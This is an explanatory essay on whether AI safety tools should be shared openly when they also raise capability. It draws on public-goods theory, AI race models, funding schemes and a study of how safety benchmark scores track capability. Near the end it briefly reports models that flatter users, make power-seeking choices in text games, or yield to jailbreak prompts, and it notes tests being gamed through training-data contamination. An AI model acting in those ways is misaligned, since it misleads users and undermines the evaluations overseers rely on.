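# Open or proprietary AI safety tools when safety methods also add capability

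## What a public good is, and why some AI safety tools stop being one

AI safety tools are methods, software, datasets and models for making AI systems safer, testing them, or protecting others from them. Many serve only these purposes, but some also make the AI system more capable or need a very capable system to work, so their owners have a reason not to share them. Economists classify goods by whether people can share them without loss and whether an owner can keep others out. Scientists and policy researchers have applied this classification to AI safety since at least 2024.

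Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a familiar example. People compare answers from a language model and mark the better ones, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those. If the raters mark down dangerous answers, the model gives fewer of them. If they also mark down answers that miss the point of the question, the model becomes more useful to customers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites RLHF as a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that the safety work also improves performance.

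Publishing the next technique of this sort could make other developers' models safer, but it would also improve their products. The inventor could instead keep the technique secret and have a better product than anyone else, but then it would protect only the inventor's own users.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, sorts technical safety work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring or intervening once a system is in use. The main kinds of tool spread across all of that:

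- Training methods, RLHF among them, change how a model behaves.
- Interpretability tools let researchers look inside a model and work out how it produces its outputs.
- Evaluations test what a model can do or how it tends to behave.
- Safeguard classifiers are filters that block dangerous requests and answers.
- Monitors follow a model's reasoning or actions while it works and alert people when something looks wrong.
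- Flaw-finding models search software for security holes so that its maintainers can repair them.
- Verification mechanisms let an outsider check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into its training.

### Rivalry, excludability and the four kinds of good

A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves others less able to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which any number of people can enjoy. A good is excludable if someone can, in practice, stop others from benefiting from it. A landowner can keep people off a field, but a householder who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from seeing by it. Paul Samuelson built the modern theory on non-rivalry in 1954, and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. Economists now usually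 call something a "public good" only if it is both non-rivalrous and non-excludable.

Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) illustrates them with food, toll roads, fish stocks and street lighting, and each kind has a counterpart in AI safety.

| Kind of good | Rivalrous? | Excludable? | Everyday example | AI safety example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
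| Private | Yes | Yes | Food | An hour on a specialised chip for running safety experiments |
| Club | No | Yes | Toll road | Testing software that a group of companies shares only among its members |
| Common | Yes | No | Fish stock | A published set of test questions, which loses value as the questions get into training data |
| Public | No | No | Street lighting | A published explanation of why a safety method fails |

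An idea can be either a public good or a club good. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2018), which explains Paul Romer's work on economic growth, points out that a machine or a trained engineer cannot work in two factories at once, while any number of factories can use the same idea. Ideas differ in whether an owner can keep others from using them. Nobody could do this with Pythagoras's theorem, but encryption or a patent can do it for many other ideas. A safety method is therefore non-rivalrous, and whether it is a public good or a club good depends on its owner's choices and the law. The chips, money and researchers used to develop it are still rivalrous.

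*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) describes large language models as non-rivalrous, because one model can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per person, but excludable, because the company that runs it can refuse access. A good with both properties is a club good, so a safety tool that is itself this type of model starts as one.

Public goods are hard to fund because people who can benefit without paying have little reason to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies may invest too little in preventing harms to third parties.

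### A safe world and the tools that produce it

In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Venice and called for the world to recognise AI safety as a global public good, one whose benefits reach every country. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, quotes their reasoning that because the risks are global, governance must be too. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compared four international statements from 2024 and found that each used the term differently. The Venice scientists meant safety protocols and ways of verifying them, while another group of researchers meant scientific knowledge about AI. In a Chinese report it meant the capacity to govern AI, and in a United Nations advisory body's statement it meant several of these things.

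Blomquist and colleagues separate a public good from the tools that help to provide it. A stable climate is a public good, and agreements to cut emissions are tools for achieving it. No country can shut another out of a world without smallpox, though a company can withhold a vaccine. Similarly, a world in which AI systems do not cause catastrophes protects everyone, including people who paid nothing towards it, but the interpretability method or monitoring software that helped to create it may still be a trade secret.

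Technical safety measures are often bound up with measures that raise capability, and states watch one another's capabilities anxiously. Blomquist and colleagues argue that under these conditions a particular safety tool can lose both non-rivalry and non-excludability, even though the safe world it serves keeps both. States may then hold back tools that would make everyone safer if shared. Blomquist and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "safety-capability paradox", in which some safety measures advance capability and some need advanced capability before anyone can use them.

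How much damage withholding a safety tool does depends on how individual efforts combine to produce safety. Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns. In the weakest-link pattern, unsafe development anywhere endangers everybody, so a tool that never reaches the least careful developer leaves the main danger in place. In the second, a single breakthrough may solve the problem, perhaps in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets its specification), but only if the discoverer lets others use it. The third requires broad participation, as common standards for safety assessment do. Withholding does damage in all three, and probably the most in the weakest-link case, because the tool's owner may be especially unwilling to help the developer who most needs it.

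The paper then sorts safety work by how far anyone can separate it from capability. On the separable side are:

- monitoring tools that detect harmful or discriminatory content;
- testing protocols and evaluation frameworks for safety properties;
- organisational measures such as plans for responding to incidents;
- transparency tools for auditing and explaining what an AI system does;
- basic architecture such as shutdown mechanisms and access controls.

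On the entangled side are:

- alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI;
- evaluation frameworks that need sophisticated AI reasoning;
- reliability improvements that also enhance performance;
- scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on work too large or too difficult for people to check unaided.

The division between the lists isn't firm, since evaluation frameworks appear on both. Interpretability is even harder to classify. Blomquist and colleagues use it to illustrate the paradox, because a better view of a model's workings might help people build riskier applications, but in their conclusions they name interpretability tools among the work that people can credibly separate from capability. Each statement may be true of different tools. If so, knowing a tool's category does little to show whether it is safe to share, and somebody has to examine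 the tool itself.

Bucknall and colleagues give an example that suggests testing can't always be separated from capability. Evaluators want to see the best a model can do on a dangerous task, so they use techniques that draw out its full ability. One such technique was to tell the model to "think step by step". This raised performance on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built into their standing instructions. Anyone who shares a testing kit containing a new technique of this kind also shares a way to make models better. Partly for this reason, Bucknall and colleagues think it is harder for rival states to cooperate on evaluations than on verification mechanisms or written protocols.

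Blomquist and colleagues present their work as a research agenda and leave the practical questions open. They offer no measure of entanglement, although other researchers have directly compared safety scores with capability scores since at least 2024. They ask how an auditor could tell real safety work from "safety-washing" (capability work under a safety label), and which funding arrangements would overcome free-riding. They also ask whether some tools might harm everyone if they fail, even though a patent can limit their benefits to a few. That last question matters for any company that treats its safety methods as private property.

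### Lost advantage, exclusion and wear

The claim that competition robs a tool of both properties runs together processes that need different remedies.

A training method might halve a model's rate of dangerous answers and also help it finish more coding tasks. If the inventor gives the method to a competitor, the inventor's own model works as well as before, but the inventor loses a lead and perhaps some customers. Strictly, the method is still non-rivalrous and only the lead is rivalrous, since two companies cannot both be ahead. There is some justification for calling the method itself rivalrous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether one person in a cinema spoils the film for another depends partly on taste, so a state that cares mainly about being ahead might reasonably count a rival's use as its own loss. But this looser usage leaves out the benefit to the competitor's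 users, who are now safer. Sharing the method causes both the owner's loss and the public's gain, and payment or a gift in return could in principle compensate the owner.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish the risk that shared safety research advances the most capable AI everywhere from the risk that it helps a rival catch up with the leader. Someone who fears powerful AI in anybody's hands will worry about a general advance even if the ranking of companies and countries stays the same. Bucknall and colleagues also treat the leaking of secrets unrelated to AI as a separate risk. For instance, a joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure could require that country to describe the infrastructure to its rival. For some tools, all three risks are small. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares such tools to the safety information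 that Boeing and Airbus share despite competing for customers, and suggests certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as candidates.

Exclusion happens when someone puts up a barrier, such as when a company keeps its code secret or licenses it on narrow terms, or a government forbids its export. The tool then becomes a club good, because outsiders can't use it even though it would work equally well for them and copying it would cost almost nothing. These barriers can change over time. Anyone with a receiver could listen to radio broadcasts until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people, and cars would stop being excludable if locks became too expensive or the police stopped prosecuting theft. Blomquist and colleagues expect advances in interpretability and robustness to become public eventually, whatever the owner's legal rights, because AI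 safety researchers habitually post their papers and code freely. Companies can abandon that norm, however. In principle, exclusion is simple to remedy, since whoever put up the barrier can remove it.

A published set of test questions can wear out. The questions can end up in the data developers use to train their next models, either by accident, because much of that data comes from the web, or because someone wants a high score. A model that has already seen the answers can repeat them, so its score is then a poor measure of its ability. Bucknall and colleagues list this problem, called contamination, among the known threats to reliable testing. It makes the test less useful to everyone, including the people who wrote it. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends keeping evaluation resources secure and maintaining them over time, so that developers have less chance to game them.

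Keeping a training method secret deprives others of something that would have worked just as well for them, whereas a test may still work only because its owner hides the questions. A general agreement to publish test questions would therefore make matters worse. A single evaluation package can have both problems if it contains fresh questions and a new technique for drawing out a model's abilities.

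### The range between open and proprietary

Few safety tools are wholly open or wholly secret. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes, with some sympathy, a proposal near the open extreme. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wants the United States and China to let each other see all AI research, which goes far beyond safety tools. Roughly speaking, everyone could see any training code or results that any AI researcher could see, and anyone could run any experiment that any researcher could run. The opposite extreme is a company that uses a tool internally and tells nobody it exists.

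Ordinary open release means publishing a tool's method, code, data or weights so that anyone may use it. Owners often publish some of these and keep the rest. For example, an owner may explain a filter clearly in a paper but keep the training examples private.

Restricted access is closer to the proprietary end. Vetted users can run the tool, usually by sending inputs over a network and receiving outputs, but they never get its code, data or weights. Companies already negotiate this kind of access to whole models. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes talks in September 2026 about a deal in which each company would test the other's commercial models over a network and keep none of the data. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, or rules for selective disclosure that spread the main principles of a safety method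 while protecting sensitive details. For tests, Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of secure environments that keep the test data private during an evaluation, which should keep the tests useful for longer. The drawbacks are that outsiders cannot inspect the tool's internals for mistakes or adapt it to their own systems, and the owner can withdraw it.

Releasing a safety tool is also different from releasing model weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its calculations. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it independently. A developer can publish its complete recipe for safety training but keep its weights private, or release its weights without explaining what it did to make the model safe. The distinction disappears only when the tool is itself a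 model, such as a safeguard classifier or a flaw-finding model, because releasing the full tool then includes releasing its weights.

The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading laboratories withhold even their older models partly because they fear distillation, in which someone trains one model to imitate another. Distillation can work from outputs alone, so even if a tool's weights stay private, a vetted user who collects enough of its answers may be able to build a rough copy.

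## When theory says that sharing a safety technique helps, and who pays for it

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers were more open. He found both good and bad effects from openness about source code, scientific results and capabilities. Openness about safety techniques seemed to him "unambiguously good", provided that it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness.

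The worry behind that condition is a close race. If every developer has the same algorithms, only chips and data separate them, and leads shrink. Bostrom imagines a leader who has a working system but needs six more months to install and test the controls. A leader who is a year ahead can take that time, but one who is only a month ahead would, by stopping, lose first place to somebody who may be less careful. Similarly, only a developer with a large lead can adopt safety measures that make its system slower or weaker and still stay ahead. Sharing a safety technique that also adds capability can shrink the lead that makes such caution possible.

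Bostrom also saw a benefit in letting outsiders work on safety. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their systems can do but much less about how dangerous they are, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outside critics would help most there. Anything a developer publishes many years before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm. A project could start open and close later, though nobody could then treat its early openness as a firm promise to share the eventual benefits.

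### Two developers and one technique

In this illustrative example, two developers are racing to build a powerful system, and the leader has a 0.8 probability of winning. If the leader wins, its system has a 0.10 chance of causing a disaster. The follower's system would have a 0.30 chance, or 0.15 with the leader's safety technique. The total risk is the sum of each developer's chance of winning multiplied by its system's chance of causing a disaster.

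| Situation | Follower's chance of winning | Leader's accident risk | Follower's accident risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader keeps the technique | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.140 |
| The leader shares it and it adds no capability | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.110 |
| The leader shares it and it helps the follower compete | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.115 |
| The same, but both developers also cut corners | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.145 |

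If the technique adds no capability, the leader loses nothing by sharing it, and will share if it cares at all about avoiding disaster. If the technique does add capability, the public still gains almost as much, but sharing lowers the leader's chance of winning safely from 0.72 to 0.63. It also lowers the chance of disaster by 0.025. Let W be the value the leader puts on winning safely and D the value it puts on avoiding a disaster. By sharing, it loses 0.09W and gains 0.025D, so a leader with no other concerns shares only if D is more than 3.6 times W. A company that counts only its own losses from a disaster may not value avoiding one that highly, even if everyone else would.

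Sharing can also increase the risk to the public. Total risk rises back above 0.14 if the follower's chance of winning passes 0.8, which would mean that the two developers had more than swapped places. A much smaller change has the same effect: the closer race only has to add 0.03 to each developer's accident risk. In this example, carelessness by both developers in a closer race is therefore a much bigger concern than the follower's improved chances.

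The leader's reluctance is easier to fix. Sharing raises the follower's chance of a safe win from 0.14 to 0.255, a gain larger than the leader's loss. If both value winning equally, the follower could compensate the leader, with money or something else, and still be better off. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that it can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

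The leader could also own a stake in the follower's success, and Bostrom suggests that developers hold one another's stock. If the leader received half the value of a safe win by the follower, it would share the technique once D exceeded 1.3W. With a stake of about 78 per cent, it would share the technique even if it did not care about disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports a related result for the race to artificial general intelligence. Making a catastrophe worse deters nobody from rushing if it hurts every competitor equally, because the harm cancels out of each one's decision, but sharing enough of the winner's gains removes the reason to rush.

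### How a closer race erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

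Each team trims its precautions until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra chance of disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all *n* teams settle on the same level:

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, safety and the chance of disaster are both 0.5. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 0.8. If enmity falls to 0.5 in the two-team race, both teams choose complete safety. In the original two-team case, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if the teams learn either their own capabilities or each other's.

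Armstrong and colleagues do not model sharing a safety technique, although they mention sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce enmity. Part of the effect follows from their formula. Suppose a technique halves the performance that a team gives up for each unit of safety, and both teams adopt it. This is mathematically the same as doubling μ. Safety in the two-team race with full enmity then rises from 0.5 to 1, because skimping on safety no longer gives a team enough of an advantage.

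Capability spillover has the opposite effect, because it narrows the leader's lead. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, again up to 1. With enmity at 0.9, a leader who is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. If shared technology cuts that lead to 0.18, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2. This is the effect Bostrom worries about, and it depends on how much capability the technique transfers.

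The team with the higher score always wins in that model, which is a strong assumption about research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. At a decisiveness of 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55 per cent chance of winning, and at 10 it gives 73 per cent. Risk mostly rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds more. A little capability spillover is therefore probably less harmful in a young field, where luck matters a lot, than near the end of a race.

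Emery-Xu and colleagues study information about rivals' capabilities rather than safety techniques, but publishing a technique can reveal how advanced its inventor is. They find that public information may lead rivals to compete less if it shows they are far apart, but to drop their precautions if it shows they are close. Public information is safer except when decisiveness is high. Their example of harmful secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal and the United States believed it was behind. By the time the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

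They also consider races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, as they would if both companies released dangerous systems. Each side then receives only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions. In their simplest case, with enmity at 0.9 and the two sides contributing equally to overall safety, each chooses 55 per cent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions counted (provided neither choice reaches the maximum). A follower that is given a safety technique may therefore still not use it fully if using it slows development.

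### When safer technology encourages bigger risks

In the worked example, the follower used the technique to become safer. It might instead use the technique to build something more ambitious at the same level of risk as before, which economists call risk compensation.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a technology race between two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, once it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

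In one of the paper's numerical cases, the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, and losing the race is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20 per cent, both states can hold back, and they use only the weaker version if the state that starts behind catches up. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always use the most powerful version they have. A shared technique that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Further cuts would reduce the total risk, because both states would already be using the most powerful version they have.

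Oddly, this means that sharing a safety technique is more likely to help when states badly want to beat each other, because they are more likely to be using the powerful version already. Sharing a modest improvement is riskier between milder rivals who are still holding back from using the powerful version. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially. In other cases, researchers could make the weaker version safer to give states more reason to choose it.

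Researchers disagree somewhat about how seriously to take the possibility that sharing a safety technique increases net risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, built with Trager, in which companies trade safety against performance. Competition can cancel the entire benefit of a safety breakthrough that every company receives, but Modeling Cooperation thinks a rise in risk is highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. Stafford and colleagues find that risk rises over a wide range of parameters in their own model. The difference may arise because their model has only a few separate versions, which forces states to jump from one level of danger to another. Real developers can usually adjust more gradually, so competition seems more likely to waste part of a safety technique's benefit than to make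 the technique harmful.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps separate techniques that encourage restraint from those that encourage recklessness. Two firms choose how fast to advance while a shared safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, but the leader is willing to pause until safety catches up when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself.

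A shared technique that raises the threshold sooner could help firms to pause, because the wait would be shorter. One that only lowers the chance of disaster at any given distance above the threshold could instead encourage them to race. Fudenberg and Koh find that even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, both may race if each expects the other to.

The models also differ on whether a close race is always worse. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard can be more dangerous when it is behind than when it is level, if it badly wants to win and its less advanced technology has a decent chance of working. Such a laggard gambles while it is behind, but if it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes more careful. Helping it would reduce the risk, contrary to what Bostrom's argument would suggest. But a laggard too weak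 to win even by cutting corners will wait, and helping it catch up increases the danger.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a game chose the unsafe option more readily, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is some evidence against treating a large lead as safe in itself, although AI companies may behave differently from people in a laboratory game.

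### Sharing everything with everyone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers a scenario in which three companies develop AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power each may put into capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent. These figures are assumptions and calculations from them, not forecasts.

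Gan then supposes that every company publishes its capability findings immediately. In that case, the companies slow to the same pace as under the common rule. No company can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying. Each company's research also advances the capabilities of all the others, so each faces the full danger it adds.

Bostrom feared that openness would narrow leads and intensify the race, but in Gan's ideal case it eliminates leads and the race stops. Both could be right about different degrees of openness, since partial openness might leave companies close together but still able to win. Real releases are partial because companies publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals also read what they publish.

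In Gan's calculations, the racing companies put 5 per cent of their computing power into safety research. If a rule raised every company's share to 25 per cent without slowing them down, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Slowing down would reduce the risk much more, because safety knowledge would have longer to build up before each new level of capability. Sharing safety techniques would presumably have similar limits if it left the speed of the race unchanged.

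### Sharing with some people and not others

If the capability that a safety technique adds is a problem, its owner could share the technique only with people who will use it for safety. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) makes this case for "dual-use" findings about alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend). It starts from the view that safeguards should advance faster than dangerous capabilities. A finding that advances both could upset this balance if everyone has it, so its discoverer could tell only those working directly on safeguards for powerful systems, perhaps through a national AI safety institute or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

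In the worked example, selective sharing is meant to move the outcome from the third row of the table to the second, where the follower's system becomes safer but its chance of winning stays the same. This is difficult if the people who need the technique work for the follower, because a company's safety team cannot easily apply a new training method without its other engineers learning how it works. Selective sharing works better when the recipient is an outside tester or a government institute with no product of its own.

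Guest and colleagues acknowledge that withholding a safety technique, even when there is a case for it, goes against scientific norms of openness and means fewer people can check the finding or build on it. They conclude that withholding will often be the wrong strategy. A mistaken safety technique that nobody outside a small group can examine may be worse than none, because people will rely on it.

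Companies may also abuse the argument. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, accepts that developers should withhold some dangerous or dual-use results but calls for better ways to tell these cases from hoarding. A company that keeps a profitable technique secret can always claim to be worried about misuse. An independent body that saw the technique could judge the claim, though companies would have to trust it with their secrets.

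One argument for sharing a technique with a small group first is that the owner can widen the group later but cannot take back a publication. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) make this point about releasing whole models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, and recommend gradual release and controlled access for researchers and auditors as alternatives. The same argument applies to a written method.

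Limiting who knows about a technique doesn't make those who know it less overconfident. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which better alignment makes a system safe enough that its developer wants to release it but still too dangerous from society's point of view. The developer collects the profits and bears only part of the harm, so it accepts more risk than the public would. Guest and colleagues propose addressing this with licensing and other government controls on release.

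### Why companies produce too few safety techniques

All of these arguments assume that the technique already exists, but someone has to pay to develop it first. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow explained why companies tend to fund too little research. Nelson argued in 1959 that a company doing basic research captures only part of its value, because much of the benefit goes to others who use the results. Arrow added in 1962 that research is risky and that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge an idea until they have heard it, and by then they no longer need to buy it.

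Guest and colleagues point out that developers can see fairly quickly whether a system has become more useful, while a reduction in large-scale risk is hard to observe. Customers do pay for safety, but only against harms they feel themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which businesses that build on an AI system bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge more for a safer one. In this model, competition among those businesses generally leads to more safety investment.

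In a second illustrative example, a technique costs 10 to develop. It gives its maker 4 in safety, plus 8 in commercial gain as long as nobody else has it. If the maker published the technique, it would lose all of the commercial gain, while others would gain 20 in safety.

| Arrangement | Does the maker develop it? | Maker's net gain | Others' safety gain | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker may keep it private | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
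| The maker must publish and receives nothing | No (it would lose 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The maker must publish and receives 6 | Yes | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| The maker may keep it private but receives 8 for publishing | Yes | 2 | 20 | 8 |

A subsidy of 6 is just enough to get the technique developed if the maker has to publish it. A maker who is free to keep it secret must be offered 8, because it earns 2 from secrecy and nothing from publishing with a subsidy of 6. Either subsidy is a good deal for the public, since the technique produces 24 in safety for a cost of 10, a net gain of 14.

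The private outcome may be worse for society than it looks. If the maker's commercial gain of 8 comes entirely from taking rivals' customers, society has spent 10 to get 4 in safety. If the 8 is new value for customers, society gains 2 overall.

Now suppose the technique is almost purely about safety, and exclusive use would bring only 1 in commercial gain. The maker would lose 5 by developing the technique and keeping it private, so the maker does not develop it. If the technique already existed, the maker would have little reason to hide it. When a safety technique also adds capability, the commercial gain helps fund its development but gives the owner a reason to withhold it. Anyone who wants more open safety tools therefore has to pay owners to publish the techniques that add capability, and fund the development of those that add little.

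### Subsidies, prizes, patents and compulsory disclosure

Subsidies can do both, and governments already use public money to develop open evaluation software. Guest and colleagues advise public funders to favour work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to how much it makes AI more useful, since companies already have good reasons to fund usefulness. Their examples include detecting unusual behaviour in AI systems and creating small-scale alignment failures to study. They admit that experts disagree about which projects qualify, and some of their reviewers disputed the examples. Funders also have to watch for safety-washing.

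*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety when their competitors are nearly as safety-conscious. A subsidy tied to publishing a safety technique at least gives others a technique they can use.

A funder pays a prize only if the technique works. Suppose that publication is compulsory and half of all attempts fail after the maker has spent the 10. A grant of 8 would persuade a maker to try, and so would a prize of 16 for a technique that works. Either costs the funder 8 on average. But with the prize, the maker has to fund the full 10 in advance and loses it all if the attempt fails, which suits a large company better than a university group. The funder also has to define success before anyone has invented the technique. That is manageable for a filter that must block a known class of requests, but much harder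 for a method of preventing deception by systems more capable than today's.

A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to control a method's use in exchange for publishing it. In the example, licence fees of 8 would leave the maker as well off as keeping the method secret, without public money. But most of the safety benefit of 20 may go to the general public, and rivals won't pay for benefits they don't receive. Enforcement would also be difficult, since one company can rarely see how another trains its models. Bostrom adds that patents create transaction costs and a company may hide unfinished work until it is ready to patent.

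Compulsory disclosure has the fewest drawbacks for techniques that companies have already developed. A government that ordered publication would get the 20 without giving anything in return, but only once, because companies would then expect another order, and the maker in the example would stop developing techniques that lose it 6. Bostrom thinks the overall effect of such a rule on technical progress is unclear, because researchers would also waste less time duplicating one another's work. He considers a single developer's choice to be open more likely to speed up research, because it gives other companies no reason to expect that they will have to publish too.

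Companies could also pay collectively. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests making AI developers buy insurance from a jointly owned insurer that funds safety research. Everyone who benefits from the research then contributes, and no member loses by funding work its competitors use. The members might still keep the results among themselves, which would make the research a club good.

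Some economists would reply that this exaggerates the need for payment, because companies also gain from publishing. Bostrom lists several ways they do. Researchers like to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish, so openness helps companies recruit. Doing original research helps a company understand other people's work. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a temporary lead even after publishing. A company may sell services that become more valuable as its free software spreads. If others adopt its method as a standard, the company benefits from having already built its systems around it.

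In the example, if benefits like these were worth 8, the maker would publish without a subsidy. If they were worth 5, the subsidy needed would fall from 8 to 3. Such benefits are probably large enough to get many techniques with little commercial value published. They are less dependable for techniques that give a real competitive advantage. Google DeepMind now limits what its researchers may publish, even though it has long recruited them partly on the strength of its publications.

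## How closely safety scores follow capability scores

An owner deciding whether to share a safety technique needs to know how much capability it would give away. Researchers long relied mostly on argument for such questions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the first broad attempt to measure how entangled safety and capability are. It checked whether the models with the best safety scores were also the most capable, and for around half of the safety tests they largely were.

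### Turning many test scores into one number

Ren and colleagues studied 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. They analysed the two groups separately, in three steps:

1. They collected each model's scores on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the tests on a common scale, so that each had an average of zero and the same spread.
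2. They looked for the weighted sum of the 12 scores that spreads the models furthest apart. This is called principal component analysis, and it gives more weight to tests that rise and fall with most of the others. The weighted sum is the model's capability score. With only two tests that rise together, each weight would be about 0.71, so a model 1 unit above average on one test and 0.8 above on the other would score 1.27.
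3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and compared the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They flipped some safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

The single number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' capability scores and 78 per cent in the base models'. For base models, it also had a correlation of 0.97 with the computing power used in training. A developer can therefore improve any safety score that follows capability just by training a bigger model.

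### Which safety scores rise with capability

The capability tests had an average correlation with one another of about 0.68, so a safety test with a similar figure is about as close to capability as another capability test would be. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| As capability rises, the safety score | Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
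|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in scalable oversight research) | 0.89 |
| Rises | ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Rises | TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Rises | MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Changes little | Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
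| Changes little | Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.20 |
| Falls somewhat | Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Falls | MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Falls | Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| Falls | WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

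The last result is almost true by definition, because models score better on WMDP when they know less. The sycophancy result is more informative, since the test's design doesn't guarantee that more capable models will flatter their users more.

The type of safety problem was a poor predictor of how closely a test's scores followed capability. Jailbreak tests and ANLI, an older test built from questions that had fooled earlier models, both measure robustness against deliberate attempts to cause mistakes. ANLI scores had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, but scores on all three jailbreak tests were negatively correlated with it.

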